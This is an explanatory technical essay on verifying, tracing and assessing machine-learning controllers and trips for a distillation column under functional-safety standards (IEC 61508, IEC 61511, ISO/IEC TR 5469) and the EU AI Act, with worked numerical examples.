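In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) agree that extracted trees often remain too complex to understand, and try to shrink them. Their software proposes an edit, reruns the policy to check how the edit affects performance and readability, and records the changes. On standard control tasks, this simplified the trees while performance stayed high.

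A person can read an entire controller and still miss a fault in it. The 31-node tree for simplified Pong is small enough to print on a page, and it had a perfect score in the tests. But when Bastani and colleagues used a logic solver to try to prove that it never loses, the solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moves back and forth and can miss the ball. The original network didn't fail from that position. The tree's readable structure made the fault easy to fix. The researchers found the branch with the bad action, added a comparison above it, and then proved that the repaired tree never loses.

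### Bounding a network's output

The table for the column can also be written as a small neural network:

steam = 65 − 25 · max(0, p − 4) + 25 · max(0, p − 6.6)

Each max(0, …) is a ReLU, a very common type of neuron. Verification software treats a network of thousands of these neurons the same way as a network of two, although only the smaller network is easy to follow.

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the steam valve never opens beyond 20% at any pressure from 6 to 7 bar. The software works out a range for each neuron over the whole interval, because testing even a million pressures would leave gaps between them. The first neuron's value lies between 2 and 3, and the second's between 0 and 0.4. The steam is therefore at most 65 − 25 · 2 + 25 · 0.4 = 25%. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it combines the first neuron's value at 6 bar with the second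 neuron's value at 7 bar.

So the software splits the range in two. From 6 to 6.5 bar, the second neuron is zero and the steam is at most 65 − 50 = 15%. From 6.5 to 7 bar, the steam is at most 65 − 62.5 + 10 = 12.5%. Both maximums are below 20%, which completes the proof for every pressure in the range.

With several inputs, the range becomes a box. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how a leading tool refines this procedure. The tool carries linear formulas through the network instead of plain ranges, which preserves part of the connection between neurons. It can also process tens of thousands of sub-boxes at once on a graphics processor.

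### Following the loop through time

A limit on the valve is not yet a limit on the pressure. To prove one, the software also needs a model of how the column responds. Suppose the pressure starts anywhere between 5 and 6 bar, steam acts on it as described above, and disturbances add or remove at most 0.05 bar a minute. The software computes all pressures that are possible after one minute, uses that range as the start of the next minute, and continues. The highest possible pressure depends strongly on how it does this:

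| Minute | Valve and column bounded separately | Valve and column bounded together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 bar | 6.00 bar |
| 1 | 6.05 bar | 5.55 bar |
| 2 | 6.38 bar | 5.33 bar |
| 3 | 6.93 bar | 5.21 bar |
| 4 | 7.48 bar | 5.16 bar |

The separate calculation pairs the highest pressure with the largest steam flow, although this controller only gives a large flow when the pressure is low. After four minutes the error has grown so much that the software can't rule out a pressure above the trip point of 7 bar. Such a result means that safety has not been proved, and the controller may still be safe.

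*Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on automated drug dosing, explains that accumulating errors limit this kind of analysis to a finite number of steps. A proof for unlimited time needs a range that the loop cannot leave. In the example, any pressure between 4 and 6 bar leads to one between 4.45 and 5.55 bar a minute later. The second range is inside the first, so the same argument applies to every later minute and the pressure never goes above 6 bar. For larger systems, researchers look for a function that plays the same role, such as a Lyapunov function, which gets smaller at each step as the plant approaches its target.

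### Which networks the tools can handle

Researchers compare neural-network verification tools in a yearly competition. The 2025 edition had 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and the 2026 edition had 30 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Both included an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The networks in the two 2026 sets about proving control systems stable or safe were much smaller, with 275 parameters in one set and roughly 1,000 to 4,000 in the other. The organisers chose these sizes for the problems, and a tool may run out of time on any of them.

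For the image classifier, the tools have to show that small changes to the pixels of a given picture don't change its label, while a proof about a controller usually has to cover a whole operating range and include the plant's response.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) tested six verification tools on neural networks that control a simulated system over 10 to 50 steps. The twelve test problems involve cars, aircraft, robots and similar machines, with 2 to 12 state variables, and none involves a process plant. The stated requirement holds in eight of the problems. The researchers' own tool proved this for six of the eight, taking between half a second and about 14 minutes for each. The largest controller among those six had 500 neurons. No tool solved the other two, a drone with 12 state variables and a docking spacecraft with only four.

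For the learned controller on the column, 50 steps would cover 50 minutes. But Rosenthal's simulated column has 40 stages, so even a model with one composition per stage has 40 state variables. Proofs for a controller on a full column model would therefore go well beyond these results, and engineers would probably have to simplify the model first.

Users also need to ask what kind of proof a tool provides. Some competing tools offer only probabilistic guarantees for large networks, and one tool's developers call its positive results "high-confidence but unsound". Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but a plant computer rounds every result. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules on rounding in 2026 but acknowledge that the result for a case very close to a limit can still depend on the software that runs the network.

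### When the plant differs from its model

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that requirements for a closed loop refer to the states of a plant model. A proof about the column's pressure therefore applies only to the pressure in the model. Such a proof is impossible without a model, which is why Bastani and colleagues could prove that their tree never loses at simplified Pong but could not prove this for Atari Pong.

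Small omissions from the model can matter. Suppose the steam acts on the pressure three minutes later than the model assumes. The controller is still the same three-row table, and the proof is still correct for the model. But in the real column, a pressure that starts 0.5 bar above the target would swing to about 0.6 bar below it, then 0.75 bar above it, and the swings would keep growing.

Engineers can allow for known model errors by including them in the disturbance. Silva and Silvestre did so for their spacecraft. Their simplified equations are wrong by 0.31 metres per step at 2 kilometres and by 115 metres at 100 kilometres, so they restrict the controller to close range. Engineers at a plant would similarly need to state where their model is accurate enough, based on measurements.

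### Two controllers for the column

An assessor, who judges whether the evidence for a safety claim is good enough, might have to compare two controllers for the column. One is a decision tree with 16 end points. Engineers have documented every branch, but nobody has proved anything about it. The other is a network of 300 neurons that nobody can read, but it has been proved that under its control the column's pressure, starting anywhere between 4 and 6 bar, never exceeds 6 bar, provided that the model is right and disturbances stay within 0.05 bar a minute.

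The assessor starts with the tree and finds this branch: "Pressure above 5.8 bar and tray temperature below 95 °C: leave the steam at 40%." The branch makes sense for product quality, since a cold tray needs heat, but it is a bad idea when the pressure is already high, and the assessor can ask for a change. They can also use the tree to plan tests, investigate an incident and see which branches a change to the plant would affect. But they cannot learn how high the pressure will go by reading the tree. As the example of the three-minute delay shows, every rule can look sensible while the loop as a whole is unstable.

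The assessor can't review the network by reading it, but the proof supports the claim that, within the stated conditions, the controller won't push the pressure to the trip point and so won't itself create demands on the safety system. Before accepting this claim, the assessor would check the model against plant data, confirm that the installed parameter file is the one used in the proof, and ask how the verification tool handles rounding. The proof covers only pressure, so the network could still flood the trays or ruin the product.

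If the cooling water then fails, the pressure at normal steam flow rises by 0.8 bar a minute, sixteen times the disturbance that the proof allows for. The proof no longer applies, and since nobody can read the network, nobody can predict what it will do. Documentation helps more here. With the three-row table in control, an engineer can work out by hand that the pressure would rise to 5.8, 6.2 and 6.4 bar and level off near 6.6, where the table closes the steam valve completely. The same calculation is possible for the 16-branch tree but would take longer.

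The assessor could therefore use the tree to look for mistakes and the proof to support a claim about normal operation. Neither would justify removing the high-pressure trip, because the trip exists for events like the loss of cooling water, which the proof excludes and nobody has tested the tree against. If the supplier could offer a proof for only one of the two controllers, the tree would be the better choice because it is usually quicker to verify. Bastani and colleagues needed under three seconds to check how far the inputs could change around a given state before their 769-node tree chose another action, while a tool for networks took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four states and ran out of time after an hour on the fifth.

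## What traceability means in functional safety

An assessor who reads a decision tree or checks a proof about a network is examining a finished controller. For equipment in a safety instrumented system (SIS), the assessor also examines its development: which hazard led to which requirement, how a designer met that requirement, and which test checked the result. In functional safety, traceability means these links, not a log of individual decisions.

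IEC 61508 distinguishes between forward and backward traceability, and the University of Edinburgh's lecture slides *IEC 61508 Techniques* (2024) reproduce its definitions. Forward traceability means checking that later stages of development deal adequately with each requirement. Backward traceability means checking that each implementation decision is justified by a requirement. The slides list nine forward links, such as from the software requirements to the validation plan, and seven backward links, such as from the code to the detailed design.

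How strictly developers must do this depends on the safety integrity level (SIL). The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023) sets out the evidence assessors should look for. At every level, each software safety requirement needs its own identifier and a link to a system requirement. At SIL 3 and above, tracing in both directions between system and software requirements is "highly recommended". This is close to an obligation, because developers who leave out a highly recommended technique have to explain why.

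### From a hazard to a line of code

The chain for the high-pressure trip on the example column might look like this. The software's time limit and the hardware addresses follow Lundteigen's worked example for a reactor, and the rest is invented.

| Stage | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard H-3 | Cooling water fails while steam keeps flowing, and the column bursts |
| System requirement S-12 | Stop the steam within 10 seconds when the pressure reaches 7 bar (SIL 2) |
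| Software requirement W-31 | Send the close command within 0.5 seconds of a reading of 7 bar or more |
| Architecture | A safety input module receives the reading, safety controller A runs the logic, and an output module sends the command |
| Detailed design | Pressure transmitter PT-101 on input card 2, channel 5; valve XV-101 on output card 4, channel 2 |
| Code | IF PT101 >= 7.0 THEN XV101 := CLOSE |
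| Test T-57 | At 6.9 bar the valve stays open; at 7.0 bar the close command follows within 0.5 seconds |

To trace forwards, an engineer starts at the hazard and checks that each row deals with the one above it. Without cooling water, the pressure rises by 0.8 bar a minute at normal steam flow, so ten seconds add about 0.13 bar, which keeps the pressure well below the relief valve's 8 bar. If the plant later installs a larger reboiler and the pressure can rise by 6 bar a minute, ten seconds would add 1 bar. The engineer can follow the links from H-3 to find S-12 and everything that depends on its ten seconds.

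Tracing backwards from the code, the engineer might find a line that ignores the pressure reading for 30 seconds after start-up. If the line can't be traced to a requirement, either a programmer added it without authority or somebody forgot to write down a real need, such as ignoring false readings while the sensor warms up. The team has to find out which before the column runs.

Tracing in either direction does not reveal a hazard that nobody thought of. Malm, Vuori and colleagues, in *Safety-critical software in machinery applications*, point out that missing requirements are hard to find because validation tests compare the software with its specification. If the condenser keeps cooling after the trip has stopped the steam, the pressure may fall so far that the column collapses inwards. If the hazard analysis overlooked this, the trace links would still be complete and the tests would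 all pass.

### The same chain for a trained network

Suppose a supplier replaces the comparison with a neural network that also receives the cooling-water flow, so it can trip earlier when cooling is failing. Engineers train it on 10,000 simulated upsets, each labelled "trip" or "no trip". The hazard stays the same, but traceability is lost at the software requirement.

CENELEC's *Railway Applications*, an April 2026 draft amendment to the European standard for railway software, notes that machine learning is useful where engineers cannot fully specify a requirement with truth tables or logic. If they knew exactly when the network should trip, they could program the rule directly. Instead, they can write something like "trip when a dangerous rise in pressure is developing", and the labels determine what counts as dangerous. Part of the specification therefore exists only in the training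 data, where it has no identifier and no wording to review.

The chain breaks again inside the network. A version with a single neuron has three parameters:

score = 2 · p − 4 · F − 10

Here p is the pressure in bar and F is the cooling-water flow as a fraction of normal. The valve closes when the score reaches zero. At normal flow this happens at 7 bar, as W-31 requires, and with no flow it happens at 5 bar. The 7 bar trip point depends on all three parameters, since (10 + 4) / 2 = 7. If retraining changes the first parameter from 2 to 1.9, the trip point moves to 7.4 bar at normal flow and to 5.3 bar with no flow. So no single parameter implements W-31, and each one also affects the trip point at other flows.

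The formula also produces behaviour that nobody requested. If the flow meter fails and reads 1.5 times the normal flow, the trip point rises to 8 bar, where the relief valve opens. In ordinary code, a rule that raised the trip point would need its own line, and backward tracing would show that no requirement justified it. An engineer can still find the problem by algebra when the formula has three parameters, but nobody would find such a problem by reading the 385 parameters of a network with five inputs and two layers of 16 neurons.

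Parts of the traceability chain still apply to AI. CENELEC treats building the model and writing the training algorithm as conventional software engineering, so developers can trace that code in the usual way. The ISO/IEC report on AI and functional safety, which India adopted as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also considers most of the chain's links applicable to the AI components closest to ordinary software. However, it finds that a model's safety requirements can be hard to define.

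Engineers can also link W-31 directly to test cases or to a proof about the whole network. For the single neuron, an attempt to prove that the valve always closes at 7 bar or more would succeed for flows up to normal and fail for higher flows, exposing the fault. But either link leaves out the design steps between the requirement and the result, which a reviewer would normally check one by one.

### Decision traceability and requirements traceability

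A supplier who advertises traceable AI usually means the decision records described earlier. They contain different links from the ones an assessor looks for:

| | Decision traceability | Requirements traceability |
|---|---|---|
| What it links | One output to its inputs, model version, training data and stated reason | Each safety requirement to its design, code and tests, and back |
| When | During operation, at each decision | During development, and again after each change |
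| Who | Software stores the record; operators and investigators read it | Engineers make the links; independent assessors check them |
| Failures it can reveal | A bad sensor reading, a changed parameter file, a command that differs from the model's output | A requirement without code or a test, code without a requirement, a change without a new test |
| Failures it can miss | Faults in situations that have not yet occurred | Hazards that nobody identified, and a sensor that fails on the day |

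The record of the 14:32 decision doesn't include a requirement for how fast the steam must fall. The traceability chain for the trip includes such a requirement, but no information about the decision at 14:32.

The 61508 Association expects developers to keep master copies of every release for as long as it is in service, and to be able to rebuild earlier versions. An investigator could then use the model's version number in a decision record to find the tests that engineers ran on that version. Rebuilding a version of a learned model would also require the training data, the training program and the random seed.

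### Controlling systematic failures through development

IEC 61508 places so much weight on how people develop software because testing can rarely show that a systematic fault is absent. The first edition of the standard's overview of techniques (IEC, 2000) gives figures for components with a record of service. Showing with 95% confidence that a component fails less than once in 100 demands requires about 300 demands without a failure. Showing with 99.9% confidence that it fails less than once in 100,000 demands requires 690,000. If the column loses its cooling water once every five years, even 300 demands would take 1,500 years.

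A simulator could run 690,000 upsets much faster. But the calculation is valid only if the test demands resemble those in service. If the simulator doesn't model faulty flow meters, none of the simulated upsets will include one. Ladkin (2024) notes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that statistical evaluation of safety-related software remains controversial.

According to statistics that Malm and colleagues present, most software defects also arise during the requirements and architecture stages, before anyone writes code. The standard therefore regulates each stage. It grades dozens of techniques for each SIL, and manufacturers turn the grades into rules for their own products. For example, ABB's manual for one of its safety controllers allows programs in structured text, a programming language, up to SIL 3, but Lundteigen reports that safety programs in it may not contain loops.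 The high-pressure trip fits on one line and needs no loop. The network with 385 parameters would need 352 multiplications, which software normally performs in loops. Without loops, a programmer would have to write out each multiplication.

Developers who follow these rules can claim a systematic capability for a component, on a scale from SC 1 to SC 4. The rating measures confidence that systematic faults will not stop the component from performing its safety function if users follow its safety manual. A controller rated SC 2 is normally limited to functions up to SIL 2, even if its hardware rarely fails. A careful process can still produce a faulty trip, so the standard also requires people outside the project to check the work.

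This check is the functional safety assessment, for which IEC 61511 describes five stages. Lundteigen explains that an assessment is mandatory before start-up and then at regular intervals during operation, for example every five years. Assessors take samples and interview staff. A checklist Lundteigen reproduces includes whether comments in the program refer to the safety functions the program implements. The 61508 Association advises assessors to look more closely at requirements that involve mathematical algorithms or control theory, and to investigate any requirement that is repeatedly rewritten.

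At SIL 1 the assessor can be one person who took no part in the work, while at SIL 4 it should be a separate organisation. At SIL 2 and SIL 3 the standard leaves a choice, and new technology, complexity and a lack of experience with similar designs all favour the stricter option. All three would apply to a trip function based on machine learning, so it would probably need assessment by an independent department at SIL 2 and by an independent organisation at SIL 3.

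### Four properties that learned models strain

An advisory annex to the standard's software part describes properties that the software and its specification should have, and gives a scale for how rigorously developers should establish them. For SIL 1 and SIL 2, tests based on judgement can be enough. For SIL 3, the annex recommends objective criteria where they are available, such as measured test coverage. Formal proof is at the top of the scale. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the next edition, keeps the annex. Lundteigen considers four of the properties difficult to achieve with AI.

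A specification has to be correct before software can meet it, and a trained network's specification includes its training data. Suppose the simulator stopped every run after ten minutes, and 200 slow upsets were labelled "no trip" because the pressure had not yet reached 7 bar. A reviewer would immediately reject a written requirement to "ignore any upset that takes longer than ten minutes", but could easily overlook the same mistake among 10,000 labels.

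Showing that software is free from design faults normally depends on people reading the code and on tools that analyse it. Ladkin observes that these methods mostly work for older, rule-based AI but not for machine learning. A formal proof can partly replace them. Formal proof has the highest grade on the annex's scale, so a verified network could have stronger evidence for the claim proved than a hand-written program would.

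IEC 61508 restricts software to keep it simple enough for engineers to verify its functions fully. Explainable AI does not meet this aim just by explaining individual decisions. Even with a faithful explanation of the 14:32 decision, an assessor could not predict what the software will do in a different upset next year. A short decision tree comes much closer to being fully verifiable.

A neural network whose parameters stay fixed gives the same output for the same inputs, apart from tiny rounding differences. It is still hard to predict, because engineers can't say in advance how it will respond to an input they haven't tested. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip manufacturer Analog Devices, makes the common objection that AI is unpredictable because it is non-deterministic. This is wrong for a fixed network, but the objection is stronger for a model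 that keeps learning in service, because the software in the plant is then no longer the software that engineers tested.

*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the British engineering institution IET, concludes that developers cannot show that AI complies with conventional good practice and will need alternative safety arguments.

### What the 2010 edition contains on AI

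The 2010 edition grades the technique "artificial intelligence fault correction" as neutral at SIL 1 and "not recommended" at every higher level. Analog Devices reads this as a judgement on AI in general. Lundteigen goes further and holds that the edition does not permit AI, but bases this on the four properties rather than on this entry. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from a German occupational safety standards body, found no usable information on AI in IEC 61508, which suggests that the entry is not a general ban.

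The wording supports the narrower reading. The entry is in a table about software architecture, among methods for coping with faults such as error-correcting codes and retrying a failed operation. The first edition describes a system that forecasts and corrects faults using rules that developers can derive from the specification and check against it. The description cites two works, from 1986 and 1989, one of which is a textbook on expert systems. Such rule-based software has little in common with a network trained on data. A passage that Analog Devices quotes from the 2010 edition matches the earlier text, so the description seems to have changed little, if at all.

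A note in the first edition also suggests a reason for the low grade. It refers to a warning that safety systems should normally discard faulty data, because only some errors can be corrected properly. If a pressure reading looks wrong, tripping the column is safer than letting software guess the true value. At least part of the objection is therefore to correcting faulty data, and would apply without AI. IEC cites a conference paper on using AI to improve software safety in connection with a different technique, an independent monitor that watches the main computer.

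The railway standard, by contrast, has an entry for "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", which covers more than fault correction. The IEC 61508 committee is reviewing the wording of that standard's entry, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards.

Even on the broad reading, developers may still use a "not recommended" technique if they can justify it. But the narrow reading doesn't help a supplier who wants a trained network to perform the trip. The neutral grade at SIL 1 doesn't by itself permit this, because the supplier would still have to write clear, testable software requirements, link each one to a system requirement, and satisfy an independent assessor that the network meets them.

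## What current standards and laws ask of machine-learning components

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has no requirements written for trained networks, so it gives a supplier and an assessor little basis for resolving a disagreement about a safety trip triggered by one. Standards bodies and lawmakers have been writing texts that address machine learning directly, but few of these are both finished and binding. Depending on the text, a supplier may need an explanation of the model's output, a log of its decisions or proof of its performance.

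The most detailed document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted. As a technical report, it provides information but cannot impose requirements, so a supplier's claim to "comply with TR 5469" would mean little.

### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 grades an AI component in two ways. The usage level describes its role in relation to a safety function, here with invented examples from the column:

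| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system and able to decide automatically | A network that closes the steam shut-off valve |
| A2 | Part of a safety system but unable to decide | A model that checks the trip's pressure sensor for drift |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A language model that helps write the trip's code |
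| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide | A language model that helps write the drift check |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | A learned controller that changes how often the pressure gets too high |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it cannot affect it | A model on the office network that forecasts steam costs |

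The technology class describes how far existing functional-safety standards apply to a component. Developers can build and review a class I component entirely under those standards. For a class II component, they must add other methods, such as special tests of the training data, but they can still establish the properties that safety requires. No known set of methods is sufficient for a class III component.

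One product can contain parts from different classes. The library that multiplies a network's matrices is ordinary code and belongs to class I, even if the trained parameters belong to class II or III. A certificate for the library therefore doesn't cover the network.

At level D the class makes no difference, because the separation protects the safety function whatever the model does. Level D is also the only level at which the model may keep learning after the component goes into use.

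The class depends more on whether people can analyse the parameters than on the name of the technology. If engineers set the parameters by hand, as in a simple linear rule, the component is class I. TR 5469 also allows class I for trained parameters that engineers have analysed and verified after training. The single-neuron trip with the formula 2p − 4F − 10 could qualify, because an engineer can calculate its trip point for every cooling-water flow and limit F to 1 to remove the fault at high readings. The version with 385 parameters could not qualify in this way.

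A model's class therefore depends partly on how well people can explain its behaviour. If they could explain it completely, developers could in theory treat the model as class I, or extract what it has learned and program that as conventional software, much as VIPER turns a network into a decision tree. An attribution for a single decision doesn't change the class, because it doesn't explain how the model behaves in other situations.

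### Three components of the column, classified

A model that advises the operator to cut the steam is normally at level C, because bad advice can lead the operator to push the pressure towards the trip point. TR 5469 likewise places a "what if" simulator for a human supervisor at level C or D. If the plant relies on the operator's response to the 6 bar alarm as a safety function, and the operator relies on the model to respond, the model becomes part of that function and moves to level A2, even though its software and screen have not changed.

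The learned controller that moves the steam valve is also at level C, because it affects how often the trip has to act. Suppose the trip has a PFD of 0.005. With the old control loop, the pressure reached 7 bar once in ten years, so the trip would fail when needed 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 times a year, or once in 2,000 years. If the learned controller lets the pressure reach 7 bar once in two years, the trip would fail when needed 0.0025 times a year, or once in 400 years. The trip is as reliable as before, but the column is five times as likely to depend on its relief valve. A supplier who claimed level D would have to show that the controller cannot change the demand rate, which is hardly possible for anything that controls the steam.

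A component's class depends on how it was made. The three-row table for the steam valve could be class I, and a network with a proof about the column's pressure could be class II. A language model that sets the column's targets is harder to classify. If nobody can establish the properties it needs, it belongs to class III, for which TR 5469 offers no route at level C either. Read literally, this would rule out the component even though a separate trip protects the column. On a milder reading, the plant may use the component but cannot claim that it reduces any risk.

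A network that performs the trip is at level A1. It needs the strongest evidence of the three components because its own error can leave the valve open. To place it in class II, the supplier has to state which properties the network needs and how to establish each one.

### From a property to an acceptance criterion

TR 5469 divides the development of an AI component into three stages: acquiring data, deriving knowledge from the data and from people, and processing new inputs into outputs. At each stage, developers choose the properties they need and break each property into topics. They then select methods for each topic and set a criterion for accepting the result. An overall argument has to connect these criteria to the acceptable level of risk for the application.

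Part of this work might look as follows for the learned trip. The entries are invented except for the labelling procedure, which comes from a road-image example in TR 5469.

| Stage | Property | Method | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring data | Robustness to noisy readings | Add sensor noise to the simulated upsets | The noise is at least as large as in a year of plant data |
| Deriving knowledge | A correct specification | Two engineers label every upset separately, and a third labels 10% again | No unresolved disagreement about a dangerous upset |
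| Processing inputs | Verifiability | Prove the network's output over the whole input range | The valve closes at 7 bar or more for any flow reading |

With 10,000 upsets, the third engineer would label 1,000. This check would catch careless mistakes, but it would miss the fault described earlier, in which the simulator stopped after ten minutes and 200 slow upsets were labelled "no trip". The sample would contain about 20 of these, but the third engineer would see the same shortened runs as the other two and probably give them the same label. A reviewer who compared the simulator's ten-minute limit with the hazard analysis would be more likely to notice the fault.

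Comparing the data with the hazard analysis is central to TR 5469's guidance on data. Developers should first check that the data include every safety-relevant scenario the analysis identified. They should then check that the test data cover the reasonable variations of each scenario, with enough examples that differ sufficiently from one another, and that the output stays stable under small changes that should not matter.

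Testing every variation soon becomes impractical. For example, an upset with four attributes (feed rate, cooling-water flow, outdoor temperature and sensor condition), each with three possible values, has 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Nine well-chosen runs can include every pair of values, such as "high feed" with "no cooling water", but only 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three values. If the network fails only when the feed is high, the cooling water is low and the flow meter reads too high, the nine runs will probably miss the failure. TR 5469 describes pairwise coverage as a measure for medium requirements and allows for stricter coverage where the risk is severe.

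Reinforcement learning is harder to test because engineers often don't know the right action in each test case. TR 5469 suggests comparing the policy with a well-tested alternative. It also suggests changing the design so that the risk no longer depends on the model, which moves the component to level C. For the column, this would mean leaving the trip as a plain comparison with 7 bar and using the learned policy only for control.

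### Explainability as one property among several

TR 5469 adopts two definitions from another ISO/IEC standard. Explainability is a system's ability to express the important factors behind a result in a way people understand. Transparency means that appropriate information about the system's internal processes is available to the people concerned. A product can therefore be explainable without being transparent, as when a controller displays "pressure 70%" but its supplier keeps the parameters secret.

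Little of the evidence in TR 5469's two worked examples concerns explanations. In the first, a car's camera system, developers need to establish seven properties, including generalisation to new scenes, robustness, diversity and confidence. Interpretability is another of the seven, but it applies only to the output stage. The second example is a warehouse robot that stops when a network detects an obstacle. Here interpretability means that the results are understandable and are as expected from the safety requirements, which is close to what engineers would call a successful test. The terms are also inconsistent within this example, since the text lists transparency as a property and the accompanying table lists explainability instead.

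TR 5469 does not require an explanation from every model, and considers this impractical at present for class II. It recommends a documented evaluation of whether the information is sufficient, understandable to its intended reader, correct, complete and reproducible. It also warns that an explanation can be clear and coherent but inaccurate. Heat maps of a network's internal activity can help developers find a fault, but an explanation of only some layers cannot justify a safety claim, because processes in the other layers may invalidate it.

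Similarly, logged inputs help investigators reconstruct an incident and field data help a plant monitor performance, but neither replaces testing before use. The main requirement is evidence of performance, and TR 5469 leaves the developer to set the pass marks, which is an important weakness. In its warehouse robot example, the criteria for correct output are headings such as "image level KPIs" (key performance indicators), with no figures. Both examples end in class II because suitable methods are available, but neither shows that a particular network passed. Two competent assessors could therefore put the same learned trip in different classes.

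### The third edition of IEC 61508

IEC is connecting these classes to its main functional-safety standard. National committees voted on a draft of the third edition between February and May 2025. The final votes on Part 1, which contains the general requirements, and Part 3, on software, closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's records. Neither record includes a result, and both list the new edition as still in development. The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*. Until then, the 2010 edition remains in force.

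The 2025 draft of Part 1 applies to class I algorithms, and to class II algorithms only together with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. IEC does not mention class III in the same sentence, but a note extends the idea of a safety integrity level (SIL) to the hardware that runs software of any class. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL 3 computer that runs a class III language model, although the rating would be no evidence of the quality of the model's decisions.

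The scope of the Part 3 draft is less clear. IEC writes that the document "does apply" to class I, then lists classes II and III after a semicolon without a verb. This can be read as including all three classes or as an incompletely edited sentence that originally excluded the last two. The first reading would conflict with the definition of class III in TR 5469, since a standard can hardly apply to software for which no sufficient methods exist. The drafts also give different locations for the definitions of the classes, with Part 1 referring to clauses 3.2.15 to 3.2.17 of Part 4 and Part 3 referring to 3.2.14 to 3.2.16. In the contents list of IEC's draft of Part 4, clause 3.2.17 defines a way of checking software tools, which suggests that Part 1 had the wrong numbers.

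The summary of changes for the final version of Part 3 doesn't mention class III, so the question stays open until the text appears. The summary lists several changes that would affect a learned trip. Traceability requirements move from the individual development phases to a new table of activities that continue throughout the software's life. New requirements cover regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change, so engineers would probably have to repeat every test after retraining a network. An additional annex on support tools could matter for the programs that train a network.

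Another annex gives guidance on "data driven systems". In the 2010 edition, this phrase refers to ready-made software that engineers configure with data, such as a railway program loaded with a track layout, so the title alone does not show that the annex covers machine learning.

According to its summary, Part 1 deals with AI by clarifying the scope and referring to guidance elsewhere. Neither summary mentions explaining or logging individual decisions. The third edition would therefore still require evidence about development and performance, and for class II most of the AI-specific requirements would come from TS 22440.

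### The unfinished TS 22440

TS 22440 is a technical specification, which can contain requirements but has a lower status than a full international standard. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC's committee on AI is writing the series with IEC's committee on functional safety. The British standards body BSI published the proposal for the guidance.

According to a summary from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will cover much the same ground as TR 5469: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI as a development tool. Development tools now include those that verify a safety function as well as those that help design it. A language model that writes test cases for the column's trip would therefore be in scope, even though it never runs in the plant. Developers are meant to use the specification alongside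 a functional-safety standard, so it would not replace IEC 61508.

Comments on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the examples, closed on 11 April 2026. In June, ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), workshop slides from a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, still listed the series as a draft. If IEC publishes its third edition before the series is final, the standard will refer the supplier of a class II trip to draft requirements. The supplier could work from the draft, but an assessor would have no fixed text to certify against.

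### IEC 61511 in 2026

Plant owners work mainly with IEC 61511, whose requirements for a process plant's SIS appear to be unchanged in 2026, with nothing new on machine learning. Booksellers began to offer an "IEC 61511:2026 SER" that year, but it seems to be a new bundle of existing documents. One reseller describes it as a pack of the standard's parts at 15% off the total catalogue price, and dates it 13 February. VDE Verlag, a German publisher of standards, lists a set with the same page count, 1,411, and dates it 30 June. Neither listing mentions a technical revision.

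The third edition of IEC 61508 would first affect a plant through the certified equipment it buys for its SIS. For example, a pressure transmitter with a learned fault detector could have a certificate that depends on the new classes.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies most of its duties to "high-risk" systems, and AI in a chemical plant is not high-risk merely because the plant is dangerous. One way a system can qualify is as a safety component in critical infrastructure, which covers the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, road traffic, and critical digital infrastructure. Refineries and chemical works are not on the list. The Act's introductory text describes these components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. A learned trip on a power station's boiler would fit this description,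 but an ordinary learned controller for the same boiler probably would not.

The other route to high-risk status is through product law. AI is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, including those on pressure equipment and on equipment for explosive atmospheres, and if those laws require an outside body to assess it. The column is a pressure vessel, and under EU law, devices that shut down such a vessel at its pressure limit are safety accessories, which usually need outside assessment. A learned high-pressure trip would therefore probably be high-risk. The learned controller would not be, as long as nobody relied on it for protection and its failure did not itself endanger people.

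For high-risk systems, the main duties relevant to a plant are these:

| Subject | Articles | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | 12, 19 and 26 | The system records events automatically, and supplier and user keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
| Explanation | 13 | Users must be able to interpret the output, and the instructions must describe any relevant means of explaining it |
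| Human oversight | 14 | The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it |
| Performance | 9 and 15 | Developers test against metrics and thresholds they set beforehand, and state the system's accuracy |

Recording every decision, at one a minute, would produce about 260,000 records for the column in six months. The Act does not explicitly require a separate record for each decision or specify which fields a record must have. It lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. A log of alarms, software updates and overrides might therefore satisfy the law even if it could not be used to replay the decision at 14:32.

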